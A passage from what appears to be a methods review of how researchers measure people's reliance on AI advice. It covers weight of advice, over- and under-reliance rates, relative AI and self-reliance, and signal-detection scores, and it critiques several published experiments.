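When the answer is a number, such as a distance or a sales forecast, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who estimates a flight distance at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km and settles on 450 km. The person has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who stays at 400 km and 1 for someone who moves to 500 km.

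If the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio is also unstable when the two are close. A person who starts at 499, hears 500 and settles on 497 gets a weight of −2 for a change of 2 km. Experts' first estimates will often be close to those of a good model, so their weights will be noisier than novices' weights and more often undefined.

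Researchers clean up extreme values in ways that can change the result. The sleep study used absolute differences, so a person who moved from 400 to 350 after being advised 500 would score +0.5 instead of −0.5, as if they had moved towards the advice. It also set all weights above 1 to 1, as is common in this literature.

Studies of advice typically report that people give it a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. People therefore tend to favour their own judgement, but the same mean could arise if everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice each time, or if people adopted it completely in three cases out of ten and ignored it in the rest. Soll and Larrick, whom the paper cites, pointed out that a mean can hide this kind of mixture.

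One proposed reason for the low weight is that people know the grounds for their own estimate but not the advisor's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this alongside anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first number. If missing grounds are the cause, an explanation should raise the weight people give to advice. But the average weight would rise whether the explanation did this only for good advice or for bad advice as well.

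A low weight can also be sensible. Suppose a person combines the two numbers according to how precise they believe each to be, where precision is the inverse of the variance of the errors. If they take the AI to be $r$ times as precise as themselves, the weight they give it is

$$w = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

A novice who thinks the AI is three times as precise as their own judgement gives its advice a weight of 0.75, while an expert who thinks it is half as precise gives it 0.33. Both weight the advice by its relative precision, and both weights are the best possible if their beliefs about precision are right and the errors are independent. A difference in weight between experts and novices is therefore not evidence that either group relies on the AI badly. There is also little pooled evidence on whether such a difference exists, because *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*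 did not analyse the judge's expertise.

The worked example has only yes/no answers, so people can't move partway toward the AI's answer. If we code the answers as 0 and 1, the weight is 1 when a person switches, 0 when they keep their answer, and undefined when the AI agrees with them. The mean weight is therefore the fraction of disagreement cases in which people switched, which is 0.43 for novices and 0.33 for experts.

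### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The measures so far count right and wrong advice together. The over-reliance rate is how often the final answer follows the AI when the AI is wrong. The under-reliance rate is how often the final answer is wrong when the AI is right.

In the worked example, the AI is wrong on 20 questions. Novices finish with the AI's wrong answer on 11 of them, an over-reliance rate of 55%. They had already made the same mistake on 8 of the 11 and switched to it on the other 3. Experts finish with the AI's wrong answer on 6.5 of the 20, a rate of 32.5%. On the 80 questions where the AI is right, novices finish wrong on 16 and experts on 4, so their under-reliance rates are 20% and 5%.

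Novices therefore seem worse at both things, too trusting when the AI is wrong and too stubborn when it is right. On a yes/no question, however, the two rates are just final accuracy split into two parts. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and $O$ and $U$ are the over- and under-reliance rates, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1 - U) + (1 - p)(1 - O)$$

For novices, this gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.73, the same as before. A group that knows fewer answers will tend to have higher rates of both kinds, however it uses the advice.

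These rates can be above zero even without AI advice. If novices had answered alone, they would still have matched 8 of the AI's 20 mistakes, which would count as 40% over-reliance. For experts the figure is 10%. Subtracting these baselines leaves 15 percentage points for novices and 22.5 for experts, so the AI seems to mislead experts more. This difference arises because experts had 18 right answers to lose on those questions and novices had only 12, so the same tendency to switch made experts lose more of them.

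Authors also calculate over-reliance in different ways, and the choice can reverse a comparison between groups.

| What counts as over-reliance | Divided by | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's wrong one | cases where the AI is wrong | 55% | 32.5% |
| Right answer changed to the AI's wrong one | cases where the AI is wrong | 15% | 22.5% |
| Right answer changed to the AI's wrong one | all disagreement cases | 7% | 17% |
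| Right answer changed to the AI's wrong one | cases where the person was first right | 5% | 5% |

The top row is the traditional version. In the third row, which follows the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, experts appear more than twice as over-reliant as novices. Both groups have the same score in the bottom row, but only because errors in the example are independent, which makes the AI wrong equally often on the questions each group gets right.

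*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation in the bottom row to trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. On the bonus questions, each team answered, saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% at the end. When a team's first answer was right, it switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time.

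That figure is low partly because the denominator includes every case in which the AIs confirmed the team's right answer and so could not mislead it. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. Gor and colleagues put under-reliance at 3.9% of the opportunities for help, but they also report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time. That would imply under-reliance of 5.6%, so the two figures probably have different denominators. They found no clear link between a team's skill at trivia and its skill at using the AIs, although nine teams are too few to rule one out.

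### The tutoring study

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AI Knows Best?* that novices rely too much on AI and experts too little. They compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone first completed a short training module on effective praise, then judged whether a tutor's reply to a student was an example of it. The guidelines they received defined effective praise as praise for specific effort instead of a generic "good job".

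Each participant saw 20 replies on each of five interfaces. One interface had no AI, and the other four showed a label from GPT-4 alone, with a written explanation of its reasoning, with highlighted words, or with both. Chen and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, so it was wrong on 4 of the 20 replies. Participants answered once per reply, so these were one-stage trials.

| Interface | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: Prolific | Over-reliance: tutors | Over-reliance: Prolific | Under-reliance: tutors | Under-reliance: Prolific |
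|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.516 | 0.536 | 0.251 | 0.223 |
| Label only | 0.703 | 0.742 | 0.660 | 0.755 | 0.206 | 0.134 |
| Label and reasoning | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.156 | 0.115 |
| Label and highlights | 0.707 | 0.762 | 0.654 | 0.792 | 0.202 | 0.099 |
| Label and both | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.839 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

As the top row shows, the tutors were right on 69.6% of replies without AI and the Prolific group on 71.4%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.45). The tutors had a credential, but it is hard to call them experts when they were no more skilled at this task than people who had just finished the training module. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. The study can therefore show how two groups with about the same unaided accuracy respond to an AI, but not the effect of greater skill.

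The same row contains over-reliance scores of 0.516 and 0.536 for people who saw no AI. These are the participants' error rates on the replies that the AI would have got wrong. They are about twice the error rates on the other replies, so the AI's mistakes were mostly on replies that people also found difficult. The tutors would therefore have made most of the errors behind their 0.660 score with a label anyway, and the score overstates how often the AI misled them.

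Subtracting the no-AI row gives the change that came with the AI, in percentage points.

| Interface | Over-reliance: tutors | Over-reliance: Prolific | Under-reliance: tutors | Under-reliance: Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | +14.4 | +21.9 | −4.5 | −8.9 |
| Label and reasoning | +23.4 | +26.1 | −9.5 | −10.8 |
| Label and highlights | +13.8 | +25.6 | −4.9 | −12.4 |
| Label and both | +20.2 | +30.3 | −9.1 | −14.0 |
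| Average | +18.0 | +26.0 | −7.0 | −11.5 |

Averaged over the four AI interfaces, the raw gap in over-reliance between the groups is 10 points. The gap was already 2 points without any AI, which leaves 8. This subtraction is fair here because the two groups started almost level. It was misleading in the worked example because experts had many more right answers to lose. The Prolific participants seem to have followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Each person saw 16 wrong labels in total, so the 8-point gap is small, a little over one extra mistake per person. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this baseline-adjusted gap could be due to chance.

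They also say that following the AI more closely raised the novices' accuracy. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points for the Prolific group and 2.0 for the tutors, but the interaction between AI assistance and group was not significant (F(1, 471) = 0.91, p = 0.341). The study therefore doesn't establish that the AI helped one group more than the other. Neither group reached the AI's 80% accuracy on any interface.

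The 471 degrees of freedom in that test indicate a statistical problem. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after estimating the averages. Ninety-five people with five scores each produce 475 scores, and subtracting four for the averages leaves 471, so the test treats the scores as if they came from 475 different people. This usually makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. The overall accuracy gap between the groups survives, because a separate test with one average per person gives nearly the same p-value (0.024 against 0.021). For the interaction, the error probably has the opposite effect, because stable differences between people stay in the calculation as noise, and the test could have missed a small interaction.

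Another test compared over-reliance between interfaces. Its reported degrees of freedom, 5 and 570, would be correct for six conditions and 576 scores, but the study had five conditions and 475 scores. The tests of the two explanation styles do account for repeated measures. In these tests, written reasoning raised over-reliance and lowered under-reliance (p = 0.004 for each), while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither style significantly changed accuracy.

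Compared with showing the label alone, adding written reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points for tutors and 0.6 for the Prolific group. Adding highlights raised it by 0.4 points for tutors and 2.0 for the Prolific group, and adding both raised it by 2.6 points in each group. Chen and colleagues report no test of these differences. They compared the groups on each interface separately and found a significant accuracy gap with highlights (p = 0.006) but not with reasoning (p = 0.35). This is weak evidence that the effect of an explanation depends on expertise, because the differences between the groups' gains are all under 2 points, less than half a question in 20.

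## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which score each type of disagreement separately. As a result, the experts and novices in the worked example have the same RAIR and the same RSR, although their agreement and switching rates differ.

### Calculating the two ratios

For each case $i$, $\text{CA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer is wrong and the advice right, and $\text{CAIR}_i$ is 1 if the final answer is then right as well. $\text{IA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer is right and the advice wrong, and $\text{CSR}_i$ is 1 if the final answer then stays right. Otherwise they are 0. The ratios are

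$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

In the worked example, relative AI reliance is 0.5 for both groups (16 of 32 for novices and 4 of 8 for experts), and relative self-reliance is 0.75 for both (9 of 12 for novices and 13.5 of 18 for experts).

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, for two reasons. If the person keeps the shared answer, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons it, the final answer came from neither the AI nor the person's first judgment, and Schemmer and colleagues regard that as collaboration rather than reliance. They also see an ethical difference between a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of an AI and one who would have got it wrong anyway.

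With several participants, researchers can pool everyone's cases or calculate the ratios for each person and average them. Casolin and colleagues prefer averaging, because people who get more first answers wrong have more influence on a pooled RAIR. In their example, one participant ignores right advice once and another follows it once, so the pooled RAIR is 0.5. If the second participant gets another first answer wrong and again follows right advice, the pooled RAIR rises to 0.67, although neither person has changed how they treat advice. Averaging avoids this, but a person with one qualifying case can only score 0 or 1, and a person with none has no ratio.

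### The two-dimensional plot

Schemmer and colleagues plot RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical axis, and call the pair the "appropriateness of reliance". These are the positions of some simple behaviours on a yes/no task:

| Behaviour when the AI disagrees | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 0 | 1 |
| Always switch | 1 | 0 |
| Switch 30% of the time, at random | 0.3 | 0.7 |
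| Both groups in the worked example | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Switch only when the AI is right | 1 | 1 |

Schemmer and colleagues call the last pair optimal but expect nobody to reach it in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

People who switch at random, however often, have an RAIR and RSR that add up to 1, so they lie on the diagonal from the top left of the plot to the bottom right. An RSR of 0.7 therefore has to be read together with RAIR, because someone who rarely switches can get that score without being able to spot bad advice.

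### From the ratios to accuracy

On a yes/no task where people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the accuracy gain depends only on the two ratios and the mix of cases. If $a$ is the share of all cases where the person is first wrong and the AI right, and $b$ the share where the person is first right and the AI wrong, the accuracy gain is

$$\text{gain} = a \times \text{RAIR} - b \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

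For novices, this gives 0.32 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.13, the 13 points calculated earlier. For experts, it gives 0.08 × 0.5 − 0.18 × 0.25 = −0.005, or minus half a point. The formula also works with more than two options, as long as nobody reaches the right answer when both their first answer and the advice were wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the pair of ratios produces complementarity. Novices have to gain more than 20 points to beat the AI's 80, while experts only need a gain above zero. If RSR stays at 0.75, the RAIR that each group needs is

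$$\text{novices: } 0.32 \times \text{RAIR} - 0.03 > 0.20, \text{ so RAIR} > 0.72$$

$$\text{experts: } 0.08 \times \text{RAIR} - 0.045 > 0, \text{ so RAIR} > 0.56$$

Other values of RSR change both thresholds, and the experts' threshold much faster:

| RSR | RAIR that novices must exceed | RAIR that experts must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | not possible |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
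| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0 |

The same scores can be appropriate for experts but not for novices, or the reverse. With a RAIR of 0.65 and an RSR of 0.75, experts reach 90.7 and achieve complementarity, but novices reach only 77.8 and don't. With 0.85 and 0.5, novices reach 81.2 and achieve it, while experts fall to 87.8. Schemmer and colleagues say the appropriate levels depend on the task. They also depend on how accurate the person is without help.

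The 2023 paper offers a quick test for complementarity, in which CA and IA are the total numbers of each type of case:

$$\text{RSR} \times \text{IA} > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times \text{CA}$$

This only tests whether the person with the AI beats the AI alone, so the experts in the worked example pass even though they would have done slightly better without advice.

### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios on a task where people judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. The fake reviews came from crowd workers. The AI was a text classifier with 86% accuracy, and the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. The researchers recruited 200 participants through Prolific and analysed data from 199, of whom 100 saw the advice alone and 99 saw it with highlights. Each participant judged 16 reviews in two-stage trials.

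The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. With an 86% accurate AI, a participant would have seen wrong advice about twice in 16 reviews, and their initial answer would have been right on perhaps one of those. That is too few to calculate an RSR for each person.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 55.5% | 53.9% |
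| Final answers right | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Change, in percentage points | −1.6 | +2.5 |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Neither group became significantly more accurate than it had been unaided, so by the paper's definition neither relied on the AI appropriately. Without explanations, people mostly kept their first answers, switching in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. These similar rates contradict Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the high RSR in the first column as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest that committing to a first answer may have made people reluctant to switch, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR.

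With highlights, people switched to the AI's answer in 38.9% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 30.5% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't just relying on the AI more, because RSR would then have fallen significantly too. The rise in RAIR was borderline (p = 0.05) and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). But RSR may still have fallen. Based on the reported t-value, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of 5. If highlights had made people 9 points more willing to switch regardless of who was right, RSR would have fallen by 9 points, which is within that range. A footnote in the paper also reports that an earlier pretest showed initial signs of a lower RSR.

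The appropriate test compares the two changes directly. Switching to right advice rose by 9.3 points and switching to wrong advice by 2.4, a difference of 6.9. If the two ratios varied independently between people, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points, too large to rule out chance. People who switch readily probably tend to have a high RAIR and a low RSR, which would make the standard error smaller, but the published figures don't include the correlation between the ratios.

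Accuracy is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. The AI was right only half the time and people were right slightly more often, so extra switching to its answers at random would have lowered their accuracy a little. Instead, the change in accuracy was 4 points better with highlights than without (p = 0.02). The trust results also support the conclusion. People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as we would expect if they were generally more willing to follow it, but highlights didn't raise trust.

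However, that 4-point difference is hard to attribute to the two ratios alone. If errors were independent, the gain formula would predict a change of −1.2 points without highlights and +0.7 with them, a difference of 1.9 points, which is only about half of the 4. Participants may also have revised answers that the AI agreed with, and neither ratio counts those revisions.

### Explanation styles and ability

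Casolin and colleagues used the same ratios, averaged over participants, to compare styles of explanation. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs using reference images and advice from an AI, which was right about seven of the photographs. Some participants saw highlighted regions of the photograph, some saw similar images from the AI's training data, and some saw both.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy gain |
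|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
| Highlighted regions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

People who saw similar images gained almost exactly as much accuracy as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. Someone measuring only accuracy would have concluded that the images had no effect. RAIR was lower with highlights than with no explanation, the opposite of the hotel-review result, but this difference was not significant. The significant differences were between people who saw images, alone or with highlights, and people who didn't.

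Casolin and colleagues then divided participants by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. Compared with highlights, the images raised RAIR and lowered RSR only in the more accurate group, and the evidence there was weak (the 90% confidence intervals exclude zero). They analysed the two groups separately and did not report a test of the difference between them.

### Correct and incorrect explanations

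An explanation can be wrong even when the AI's answer is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculated the ratios separately for correct and incorrect explanations and compared experts with non-experts. They recruited 136 people from birdwatching and conservation groups and from Prolific, and tested them on six birds. A clustering algorithm used the results to sort the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on the test, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

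Everyone then identified 12 birds in two-stage trials. The AI was right on six and wrong on six, and three of the explanations in each group were correct. About half the participants saw a sentence describing the bird, and the others saw the three most similar training images. A sentence was incorrect if it contained a factual error about the species the AI had named. Images were incorrect if at least two of the three showed another species. Everyone saw an explanation, so the study compares correct explanations with incorrect ones and can't show whether having an explanation helps.

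An explanation is "correct" here if it fits the AI's answer, whether or not it fits the bird. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three example images were of Tennessee warblers. This explanation counted as incorrect, although it showed the participant the right species.

Experts' RAIR was 16 points higher with correct images than with incorrect ones (p = 0.10), while their RSR was lower with correct images (0.29, compared with 0.57). Seeing three images of the species the AI had named seems to have made experts more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Non-experts' RAIR was 26 points higher with correct images (p = 0.01), and their RSR did not change significantly. With sentences, the differences were small, and assertive and cautious wording did not differ significantly in their effects.

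Morrison and colleagues summarise these changes in a measure they call "deception of reliance", the straight-line distance between the two points on the RAIR–RSR plot. For experts who saw images, it is √(0.16² + 0.28²) = 0.32. The separate differences are more useful because the distance doesn't show whether each ratio rose or fell. It would also be 0.32 if correct images had raised both ratios by these amounts.

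### Reconstructing the expert comparison

Morrison and colleagues conclude from their regressions that expertise moderates the effect of a correct explanation on RAIR, for both sentences (p = 0.05) and images (p = 0.03), and that experts have a higher RSR. But the regressions appear to use the wrong denominators, because they include every case in which the AI was right (for RAIR) or wrong (for RSR) instead of only the cases that qualify for each ratio.

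The problem is clearest for the non-experts who saw images, who gave only 25 right first answers in 300 attempts. If the regression for RSR used only right first answers, the smallest possible share above zero would be 1 in 25, or 4%. The published coefficient for wrong advice with incorrect images converts to 2.7%, or 2 in 75, and the group's 25 members saw that combination 75 times, three times each.

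The other coefficients convert to whole numbers of cases in the same way. We can reconstruct the proper ratios from them and the published accuracy figures if we assume that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with and correct two apparent misprints in the coefficients.

| | Non-experts, sentences | Experts, sentences | Non-experts, images | Experts, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 21 of 336 | 237 of 492 | 25 of 300 | 231 of 504 |
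| First wrong, AI right | 152 | 82 | 132 | 123 |
| Ended up right | 136 | 61 | 108 | 80 |
| RAIR | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| First right, AI wrong | 5 | 73 | 7 | 102 |
| Stayed right | 2 | 55 | 3 | 70 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Experts have a higher RSR in this reconstruction, but the non-experts' figures are based on 12 answers in total. Most of the large effect in the regressions comes from knowledge of birds. Among participants who saw images, experts kept a right answer in 70 of the 252 cases with wrong advice, and non-experts in 3 of 150. But experts had been right in 102 of those cases before they saw the advice, and non-experts in only 7.

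The same denominator undermines the finding on moderation. In the regression for RAIR, an expert who already knew the bird counts the same as an expert who rejected correct advice. Experts knew about half the birds, so a better explanation had less room to raise their score. In the separate averages for images, the effect was 26 points among non-experts and 16 points among experts, and Morrison and colleagues don't report a test of that 10-point gap. For sentences, the effect among non-experts was only 3 points (p = 0.68).

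They also report no moderation for RSR, but the data for sentence explanations could hardly have shown any. Non-experts never kept a right answer when both the advice and the sentence were incorrect. A logistic regression can't produce a usable estimate from a group with no successes, which explains the reported p-value of 0.98.

Even the fall in experts' RSR from 0.57 to 0.29 is uncertain. The reconstructed RSR for the two conditions together is 0.69, higher than either average. Averages over participants can differ from pooled figures, but a gap this large suggests that participants with no qualifying case may have counted as zero. If so, part of the fall could have occurred because experts knew fewer of the birds that came with correct images.

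Morrison and colleagues also found complementarity among experts. With the AI's help, experts scored 57% when they saw sentences and 55% when they saw images, compared with 48% and 46% alone. The AI scored 50%. Non-experts improved far more, from 6% to 46% with sentences and from 8% to 43% with images, but stayed below the AI. But as in the hotel-review experiment, the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 50%. The model had been right on 1,609 of the 1,864 photographs (86%) from which they drew their sample. If experts who saw images kept the same reliance ratios with an AI of that accuracy, and errors were independent, they would score about 74%, well below the AI alone.

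### Expertise in more recent studies

According to Wolczynski and colleagues, the usual view is that experts reject even superior advice, while novices follow poor advice. They cite research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice and novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. On this view, experts should have a lower RAIR and a higher RSR than novices. The reconstructed bird figures fit this pattern, and the difference in RAIR is based on many cases. But a high RAIR was sensible for non-experts who could name fewer than one bird in ten, because they had little reason to keep their first answers.

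Later comparisons of experts and novices often can't be used to calculate both ratios. The tutoring study by Chen and colleagues used one-stage trials, which don't record participants' answers before they see the AI's advice. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the AI never gave wrong advice, so relative self-reliance can't be calculated. Raees and Papangelis found in their 2026 review that studies often don't relate expertise or task difficulty to the reliance measures they report, and that most measure expertise only once, by self-report.

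Studies of incorrect explanations are also rare. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts only three, including the bird study, that directly varied whether explanations were correct. In another of the three, which used text explanations for a task on architectural styles, incorrect explanations lowered participants' accuracy with the AI and left them worse at the task when they later worked alone. RAIR and RSR wouldn't capture that later loss, because both take the first answer as given.

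## Telling good advice from bad, as distinct from following advice

A person who becomes more willing to follow the AI will accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. This raises their relative AI reliance (RAIR) and lowers their relative self-reliance, even if they have learned nothing about which answers to trust. If an explanation led someone who switches to the AI's answer at random to switch in 60% of disagreements instead of 30%, their RAIR would double, and a researcher who looked only at RAIR would think the explanation had helped.

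*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by a few points, and tested whether people's extra following of the AI was concentrated on correct advice. The increase did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against reading the gain as an improvement in telling good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The test was imprecise, however, so a modest improvement remains possible.

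### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong (discrimination) from a general willingness to follow advice. Psychologists use it for tasks such as spotting tumours on scans, where people can find more tumours just by saying "yes" more often. With AI advice, the person is trying to detect when the AI is right. Each time the AI disagrees with them, they judge how trustworthy its advice looks and switch to its answer if that impression passes a threshold. Right advice tends to look more trustworthy than wrong advice, but some wrong advice looks as trustworthy as right advice.

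In the standard model, these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive $c$ means the person is reluctant to switch.

Both numbers come from two rates. The hit rate (HR) is how often people follow right advice that contradicts them, which is RAIR. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is how often they follow wrong advice that contradicts them, which is 1 − RSR. Then

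$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.25) = -0.67$. In the worked example, the hit rate is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate 0.25 for both groups. Their $d'$ is therefore 0.67 and their $c$ is 0.34. People who switch at random have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their $d'$ is zero however often they switch.

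The next table keeps $d'$ at 0.67 and moves only the criterion, from reluctant at the top to willing at the bottom.

| Criterion | RAIR | RSR | Novices' accuracy | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 65.5 | 90.4 |
| 0.34 (worked example) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 73.0 | 89.5 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 75.8 | 88.4 |
| −0.34 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| −1.45 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 80.4 | 82.1 |

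An explanation that moved both groups from the second row to the fourth would raise novices' accuracy by 5 points and lower experts' by 2.5, although neither group had become better at judging advice.

The best threshold depends on how common the signal is and how much each kind of error costs, a standard result that *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) applies to warning systems. If all errors cost the same, the best criterion is

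$$c^* = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{d'}$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which the person is first wrong and the AI right, and $b$ the share in which the person is first right and the AI wrong. This gives −1.45 for novices and 1.20 for experts, the bottom and top rows of the table. Novices in the example are therefore much too reluctant to switch, and experts somewhat too willing, although their criterion is the same. Even at their best thresholds, the two groups beat the better partner by only 0.4 points. A $d'$ of 0.67 is too low for much complementarity, wherever people set the threshold.

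Based on the averages in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review study, highlights made people slightly better at judging advice ($d'$ rose from 0.04 to 0.23) and more willing to follow it ($c$ fell from 0.56 to 0.40). In Casolin and colleagues' bird photograph study, similar images also made people more willing to follow advice compared with no explanation ($c$ fell from 0.72 to 0.42), but worse at judging it ($d'$ fell from 0.99 to 0.79). The higher RAIR in that study therefore seems to reflect greater willingness to follow advice.

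Two rates always yield exactly one $d'$ and one $c$, so these conversions cannot test whether the bell-curve model is right. Averages also hide differences between people. A rate of 0 or 1 has no finite $z$, and individual participants often have such rates when they each have only a few qualifying cases.

### Signal detection in studies of AI advice

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study how well people catch a system's inaccurate and unfair outputs. To study unfairness, researchers first have to choose a standard for what counts as unfair. Langer and colleagues treat an AI error as the signal, so a hit means catching a mistake. Treating correct advice as the signal instead would leave $d'$ unchanged but reverse the sign of $c$, so readers comparing papers need to check which signal each one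 uses. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both what participants learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information affected how well they found errors.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application to AI advice. It re-analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they followed it 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a $c$ of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to take advice.

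Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points in the pooled estimate. Tiebreakers did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right in about 60% of the disagreements. Their $c$ was about −0.31, compared with 0.63 for the advised people. Berger and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to people's poor discrimination between right and wrong advice, but the tiebreakers discriminated hardly better. They sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.48, compared with the advised people's 0.43.

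In four of the datasets, some participants also saw explanations, in 16 conditions. Explanations had no consistent effect on $d'$ or $c$. Berger and colleagues also took five datasets in which the same people answered with and without AI, and divided participants into thirds by unaided accuracy. They found no systematic differences between high and low performers, and conclude that people do not adapt their use of advice to their own ability. The formula for $c^*$ supports this conclusion, because it implies that low performers should have had a clearly lower criterion than high performers.

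For the four datasets in which different people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched by comparing the two groups on each case. They set the rate to zero where the group with AI had moved away from the AI's answer or where the calculated rate was above 1, which can distort both $d'$ and $c$.

One-stage trials need another approach, because nobody knows which answers the advice changed. Schoeffer and colleagues start from how often the final answer matches the AI's. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong and match the AI in a share $A$ of cases, expected accuracy on a yes/no task is

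$$(1 - p) + (2p - 1) \times A$$

where $p$ is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, each extra 10 points of agreement adds 6 points of accuracy without any judgement at all.

A proposed score from 0 to 1 measures judgement separately, by showing where a person's accuracy falls between the lowest and highest values possible at their level of agreement with the AI. The score still depends partly on willingness to follow advice. With an 80% accurate AI, someone who copies its answers at random in half the cases scores 0.5, and someone who does so in three quarters scores 0.25, although neither can judge its advice. The score also credits people for what they already knew. In the worked example, novices score 0.45 and experts 0.77, although both groups respond to disagreement in the same way.

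### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

A low $d'$ could mean that people missed clues or that there were none to find. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same cases. They were responding to a contradiction in earlier work. When people with an AI score below the AI alone, researchers conclude that those people should have followed its advice more. But when the same researchers count errors, they often find that most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

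The framework reduces each case to a choice between two recommendations, the person's own and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's, which is the switch fraction on disagreement cases. Guo and colleagues then define a series of scores:

- The rational baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better.
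- The rational benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how they relate to the truth, and picks the recommendation more likely to be right.
- The value of rational complementation, $\Delta$, is the benchmark minus the baseline, or how much anyone could gain by choosing case by case.
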